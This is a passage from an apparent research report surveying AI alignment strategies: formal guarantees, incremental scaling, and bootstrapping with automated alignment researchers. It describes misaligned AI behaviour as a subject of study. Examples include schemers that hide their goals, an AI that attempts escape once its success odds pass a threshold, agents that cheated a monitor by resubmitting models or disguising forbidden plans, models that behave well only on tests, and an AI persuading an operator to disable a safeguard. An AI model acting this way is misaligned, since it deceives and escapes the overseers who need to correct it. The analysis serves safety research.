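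One of their theorems shows how many unseen requirements a developer has to check. Suppose losses run from 0 to 1, and the developer wants to rule out a system that misses more than 5% of requirements by more than 0.1. The developer can draw 185 requirements at random, test each on 35 fresh examples, and accept the system only if it passes them all. A system that bad would pass at most 1% of the time. The test takes 6,475 examples, which is practical for many tasks. However, a good system that only just meets its thresholds might fail by chance.

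Training is harder. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that a developer can meet every training requirement by training a series of models and picking one at random for each use. Each new model gives more weight to the requirements that earlier models did badly on. The proof assumes that a single model could meet all the requirements by some margin, and that training reliably finds a good model for any weighting. With 100 requirements and a net margin of 0.1, the theorem shows that training about 29,500 models is enough, though fewer might be enough in practice. The guarantee applies only to the average over the models, so an individual model could still be bad.

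They don't establish when meeting the training requirements leads a system to meet unseen ones, which is the most important question for learning. All their guarantees also depend on Hoeffding's condition, now applied to the requirements themselves, so the unseen requirements have to come from the same collection as the tested ones. This is progress, because people find it easier to list many specific requirements than to state one perfect goal. But the collection won't include a requirement that nobody thought of, or one whose violation nobody could detect. An AI that reports only the mistakes its reviewers would find could pass every requirement the reviewers can score.

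Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest using an AI to propose requirements and search for missing ones. They acknowledge that it might share blind spots with the system it is meant to check.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Another approach is to cover every situation at once with a proof. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues describe systems with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

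For an AI that controls a power grid, the world model would contain the physics of the network, and the specification might require that no line carry more than its rated current. The operators could then let an AI they don't understand propose settings, and use only those that come with a valid proof that they meet the specification. As long as the world model was right about everything the specification depends on, those settings would meet it even if no one had tried them before, and whatever the AI's goals were.

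Mathematics is close to an ideal case for this because, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua observe, a proof that passes a sound check is exactly the result people wanted. In other fields, it is much harder to find a criterion that matches what people want as closely.

The main objection is that the proof applies only to the world model, so the real system can still fail from a cause the model omits, just as the Tacoma Narrows deck would have failed despite a stability proof that ignored flutter. A model of a power grid might omit an operator whom the AI could persuade to switch off a safeguard. An AI that advises people or does research affects the world mostly through what people do, and nobody has a mathematical model of human behavior good enough for such a proof.

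One reply is that the model doesn't have to be exact. Its builders can use a set of probability distributions, as infra-Bayesians do, and require the proof to hold for every member of the set. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), which studies learning with such sets, refers to Dalrymple for examples of situations where ordinary probabilities aren't enough. Using a set helps with causes that people know about but can't measure well. For causes nobody has thought of, operators can compare the model's predictions with events as they happen and switch to a simple backup when the two diverge. That works on a grid if the backup is fast enough, but not if the first divergence is already a catastrophe.

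The 2024 paper is a research plan and doesn't contain such a guarantee for a general-purpose system. That year ARIA, a British government research agency, began a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, led by Dalrymple, to develop the tools and try them on limited problems such as managing energy networks. Limited problems are a sensible place to begin because engineers already have world models they trust for them. ARIA also helped fund *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*.

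## Advancing in small steps instead of by theory

No alignment theory is ready for the systems now being built, and the large AI companies are not waiting for one. They expect each new model to be only slightly more capable than the last, so it should lie only slightly outside the tested range. Developers can then test it, fix what goes wrong and build the next one. If the steps are small enough, nobody has to make one large extrapolation from today's systems to superhuman AI. The X-1 passed the speed of sound this way, although its designers had no usable theory for speeds close to that of sound.

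### Approximate continuity

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind hopes to avoid severe harm from AI. Its first author, Rohin Shah, had argued with Kosoy about mathematical theory five years earlier. Shah and his colleagues grant that some other approaches could give stronger theoretical guarantees. But they think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, and they doubt those approaches will be ready in time. They therefore concentrate on methods that developers can quickly add to existing ways of training models.

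Their plan relies on what they call *approximate continuity*, the assumption that general AI capabilities will grow fairly smoothly and predictably with compute, data and research effort. The assumption allows for surprises that are rare, affect only narrow skills, and don't take a model from complete failure at a task to reliable success in one step. If it holds, developers can prepare for the next few increases in scale and leave more capable systems until later. For example, they can strengthen the barriers around a model before its successors learn to break out.

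The evidence is reasonably good for general ability. Shah and colleagues cite a study in which researchers predicted scores on broad tests to within 20 percentage points when compute grew tenfold. In another, researchers predicted the average error across 17 tasks to within one point, using a twentieth of the compute. Scores on single tasks sometimes jump, but the team found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to over 90% correct. Still, an error of 20 points is large if a model becomes dangerous somewhere between scores of 50% and 70% on a task. Shah and colleagues advise caution in forecasting capabilities "in the absence of a theory that precludes discontinuous performance gains".

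Approximate continuity also doesn't limit how quickly the steps come in calendar time. If AI speeds up AI research, developers might take steps in a few months that once took years. They might not have time to study each step before the next, as the X-1's engineers could with each flight. Shah and colleagues expect that AI will eventually have to do the vast majority of the thinking in safety research for it to keep up.

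A bigger gap in the argument is that behaviour can change abruptly even when ability grows smoothly. The stress in Galileo's pillars rose steadily with size, but the pillars stood until they broke. Suppose a misaligned AI will try to escape only when its chance of success reaches 80%. If that chance is 5% for the first generation and rises by five percentage points with each new one, the first 15 generations behave perfectly and the 16th tries to escape, although ability grew by the same amount at every step.

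The commentary *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans* calls the continuity assumption "scary as all hell". However, the plan covers only AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and it leaves the new risks of superintelligence for future work.

### What people can learn before the first critical try

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano says he thinks Yudkowsky often conflates two claims. Christiano accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejects the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. The Space Shuttle's first descent from orbit, for example, had to succeed, but its engineers had already learned a great deal from wind tunnels and simulated descents.

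Christiano points out that researchers can already build toy models of alignment failures. He also sees no reason why an AI's alignment would have to survive a drastic jump in intelligence, since developers can keep training it as its intelligence gradually increases. He doubts that a very capable AI could hide its abilities while waiting for a chance to cause trouble, because developers constantly train models to do impressive things, which selects against any model that holds back. Before anyone has an AI that can build molecular machines, he argues, an earlier one will have done something slightly less impressive.

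Advancing in small steps works better against hidden abilities than against hidden motives. Christiano himself agrees with Yudkowsky that, at some level of ability, AIs with very different motives would all perform well in training, because they would lose influence if they performed poorly. Developers could then watch a system's ability grow and still not know why it cooperates.

He also concedes that engineers usually solve problems because failures force them to, while companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment. For some of the most important questions, he expects people to depend unusually heavily on careful reasoning. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions, but not so much harder for science.

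The scientific difficulty may be larger than he suggests. Christiano says that we won't get clear evidence about which analogies are right, and a toy model of deception is useful only if it resembles real deception in the relevant ways. John Scott Russell had plenty of ship models to experiment with, but he couldn't tell what the results implied for full-size ships. In the later before-and-after argument, too, developers can run many experiments, and the only dispute is whether the results will carry over.

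### Bootstrapping, one handover at a time

If alignment research has to keep pace with AI, AI itself is the obvious source of extra researchers. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, proposed using it this way in 2023. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that frontier models were already helping to develop their successors, and asked whether these models could also help to align themselves.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, describe how such a plan might work. They belong to the UK's AI Security Institute and are critical of the plan, but their outline is a fair one:

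1. Developers build an AI research agent and satisfy themselves that it isn't *scheming*, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.
2. Many copies of this agent work with human researchers on aligning a slightly more capable agent.
3. They combine their results into an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the new agent is not scheming.
4. If the risk looks low enough, the developers deploy the new agent, which joins the research on its own successor.
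5. The cycle repeats, and the agents take over more of the work each time.

The hope is that each agent can align the next one because the gap between them is small. But the risk of failure grows with each handover. If each handover is 99% reliable and the errors are independent, the chance that twenty in a row succeed is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. For a 99% chance of getting through all twenty, each would have to be 99.95% reliable, which would be hard to show because each handover happens only once.

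Taking smaller steps helps only if the risk falls faster than the size of the step:

| Handovers | How the risk changes | Risk at each handover | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | (starting point) | 1% | 82% |
| 40, each half the size | Stays the same | 1% | 67% |
| 40, each half the size | Falls by half | 0.5% | 82% |
| 40, each half the size | Falls to a quarter | 0.25% | 90% |

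Nobody has measured how the risk changes with step size, so the case for many small steps depends on a guess about which of the lower rows is closest to the truth.

Errors that are shared across handovers, rather than independent, can raise the chance that every handover succeeds. Suppose the only danger is one flaw in the method, which has a 1% chance of existing and would ruin every handover. Each handover is still 99% reliable, and the chance that all twenty succeed is also 99%, because they succeed or fail together.

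The danger is a shared flaw that stays harmless for a while. For the original twenty handovers, a 30% chance that all the developers' checks share a blind spot, which agents can exploit from the fifteenth handover on, would lower the chance of twenty successes from 82% to 57%. The first fourteen handovers would go just as well as they would without the blind spot, so a long run of successes would give the developers no reason to stop. Failures can also spread, since a secretly misaligned agent helps to assess its own successor.

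### What automated researchers have done so far

AI agents can already do some alignment research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, power seeking, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. The best method in the study also worked on larger models.

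For each failure, five agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method and write it up, and then spend about half an hour retraining a small model of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. It could not copy the answers of a stronger model. A separate program then scored the retrained model on three to five benchmarks without showing the agent any of the test questions. For each benchmark it calculated

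fraction closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

The program combined these fractions by multiplying them and taking the matching root. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks but only 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 57%, but the combined score is (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3), or 40%. An agent therefore couldn't make up for neglecting one benchmark by doing very well on the others. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

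For each of the ten failures, the best-scoring method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had not known about. The researchers then tried a selected method for each failure on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the improvement held. But when agents optimised for a single benchmark, the gains did not carry over to other benchmarks.

For comparison, 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%.

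The contest was uneven because the agents could see their scores and try again, while the people could not test their ideas. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison, and they note that the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts, so luck makes it look somewhat better than it is. It is still good evidence that agents can find useful methods cheaply when they have a score to aim at. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers paid the human participants $150.

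In a further test, a weaker model helped align a slightly stronger one, as bootstrapping requires. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its usual alignment training. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the Opus model scored 65% on a simulated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, the two models were almost equally capable, and the 65% is probably slightly inflated because Sonnet had used the same audit to choose among more than 50 attempts.

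A monitor caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to get another chance at a higher score, but in a few, an agent disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the cheating attempts became a reported method. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that one that tried harder could tamper with the scoring.

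The word "well-characterized" in the paper's title is an important qualification, because the agents worked on failures that people had already identified and learned to measure. An earlier version of the study on Anthropic's blog has a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also worry that the most serious failures may appear only when a model works for days at a time, which would make experiments slow. Alignment might then improve more slowly than ability, where feedback is easier to get.

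### Convincing but wrong safety assessments

Bowkis and colleagues argue that bootstrapping could fail even if no agent tries to sabotage it. The agents and their human colleagues could produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment, and deploy a misaligned AI because of it.

Their argument starts from the fact that alignment research includes both tasks with clear answers, such as proving a theorem or getting a program to run, and tasks that depend on judgement. Human judgement is systematically poor on some of the latter, such as deciding what an honesty test on today's models implies about a more capable model in a situation nobody can safely recreate. If people's ratings on these tasks are unreliable, agents trained on the ratings will learn to produce work that looks right to people.

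Human researchers make mistakes too. In most sciences, later experiments expose them, as when physicists abandoned the aether, the invisible medium that light was thought to travel through. In alignment, the experiment that exposes a mistake might be deploying a misaligned AI. Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI agents' mistakes to be harder to spot. Training removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the rest, and some of those may be unlike anything a person would do. For instance, an agent might write a test for scheming and save it under a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it.

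Even correct studies can together lead to a wrong conclusion if they share an assumption. Suppose one new agent in ten is scheming, honest agents always pass, and each of ten studies has a 30% chance of missing a schemer. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss a schemer is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million, and an agent that passes all ten has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being a schemer. But if there is a 5% chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption and therefore miss a schemer together, an agent that passes all ten has about a 1 in 180 chance of being one. Adding more studies with the same assumption would barely lower that chance.

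The results of Chen and colleagues don't refute this argument. Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had benchmarks, partly because Bowkis and colleagues had warned about tasks that people can't supervise well. Chen and colleagues' agents did the measurable part of the work, and people still have to judge whether the benchmarks measure the right thing.

Bowkis and colleagues show that wrong assessments are possible, but not how common they would be. Christiano is more optimistic, because in almost every field people find it much easier to check a solution than to produce one. Researchers could test which view is closer to the truth. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ends, so that the answers are known, or having one team hide errors in a set of papers while another looks for them. Their possible remedies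 also include a detailed understanding, based on both theory and experiment, of how training on easy tasks carries over to hard ones. That would be a theory in this report's sense, so even some people who work on bootstrapping think it may need one.

### When trial and error stops working

John Wentworth describes ordinary engineering as a loop in which people try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), he argues that we will probably survive if this loop works for AI alignment, so researchers should focus on the cases where it fails. A sudden jump in ability or a deceptive AI could break the loop, but he thinks some less dramatic causes are more likely.

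People can accidentally train a system to hide its problems. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages. The programmers soon write software that fails without reporting an error, so the executive sees fewer problems while customers have as many as before. He thinks training on human ratings works in much the same way.

The loop can also fail because nobody asks the right question. Somebody might ask an AI for a cheap fusion generator, test it thoroughly and publish the plans, without asking whether someone could easily turn it into a bomb. In a real case, leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but its damage to health took decades to become clear, and no short laboratory test would have revealed it.

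Trial and error needs a measure of success. In an example Wentworth borrows from Christiano, someone can learn by experiment how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but such experiments won't help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for her.

Critics object that Wentworth presents a false choice between a world where iteration works and one where it doesn't, because people can partly decide which one they live in. They can release models more gradually, test more capable systems under tight restrictions, and allow more time between models. This is a good objection to treating the two kinds of world as fixed. But a company that slows down alone may lose its lead, so much of this would require AI companies and governments to compete less fiercely.

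*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) considers a favourable case, with an AI of roughly human ability, a very cautious team and a great many researchers studying the AI's internal workings. Its rough guesses for the risk of disaster are 25% from jumps in ability, 50% from deception and 70% from confusion about the goal. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. The essay argues that iteration would probably fail, but that nobody can be sure because other fields have made progress despite serious obstacles.

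The discussion under the essay is about what we can infer about motives from behaviour. A commenter objects that training selects for what a system outputs and not for how it thinks, so an AI may score better by pretending to search its own mind for problems than by doing so. The essay's author compares alignment to teaching algebra, where a student who passes harder and harder tests without a teacher in the room probably understands the subject. The reply is that people who measure one thing as a sign of another are often so wrong about the connection that they would do better to ignore the measurement. This is too pessimistic as a general rule, but the small-steps approach does need somebody to understand, at least roughly, how the behaviour in a test relates to the behaviour that matters, because the result is uninformative otherwise.

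Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, has said that if developers only have to train away bad behaviour that is easy to detect, alignment is no harder than inventing the steam engine was, and he expects them to manage it. In response, Michael Dickens, who has criticised AI companies' plans for bootstrapping, asks what would follow if alignment turned out to be fairly easy.

Dickens replies that even the steam engine took many attempts. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built the first steam-powered vehicle in 1769. The vehicle reportedly had no brakes and ran into a wall. Pumps don't need brakes, so decades of experience with pumps had not revealed the problem. Dickens asks readers to imagine building that vehicle in 1765, knowing that any serious mistake would kill them.

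The comparison supports the point that an easy problem can still be deadly if people get only one try. It is weaker as an argument for formal theory, because anyone who thought about a heavy machine rolling downhill could have foreseen the need for brakes. Informal causal understanding would have been enough if somebody had used it. Cugnot could also have tested his vehicle slowly in an open field. The main dispute is whether AI developers have an equivalent.

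### A problem caught before release

A company might test a new model before release, find that it doesn't reliably stay within what it is authorised to do, and cancel the release.

Such a case would count in favour of small steps, because the tests would have revealed a serious problem while the company could still act on it. But it would also show that the company's training had not prevented the problem, and nobody would know how many other problems the tests had missed. Cancelling a release is a safeguard only if testing is safe. With a sufficiently capable model, the first critical try could happen inside the company, before anyone had decided whether to release the model.

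How a developer responds to a problem matters as much as finding it. Suppose a developer retrains a model until it passes a test it had failed, and this removes the underlying tendency 70% of the time. The other 30% of the time, the model learns to behave well only in that test. The model passes either way, so there is still a 30% chance that it has the problem. If the developer has held back a different test that catches half of the models that still have the problem, a pass on that test lowers the chance to about 18%. More held-back tests would lower it further only if they caught models that this one missed.
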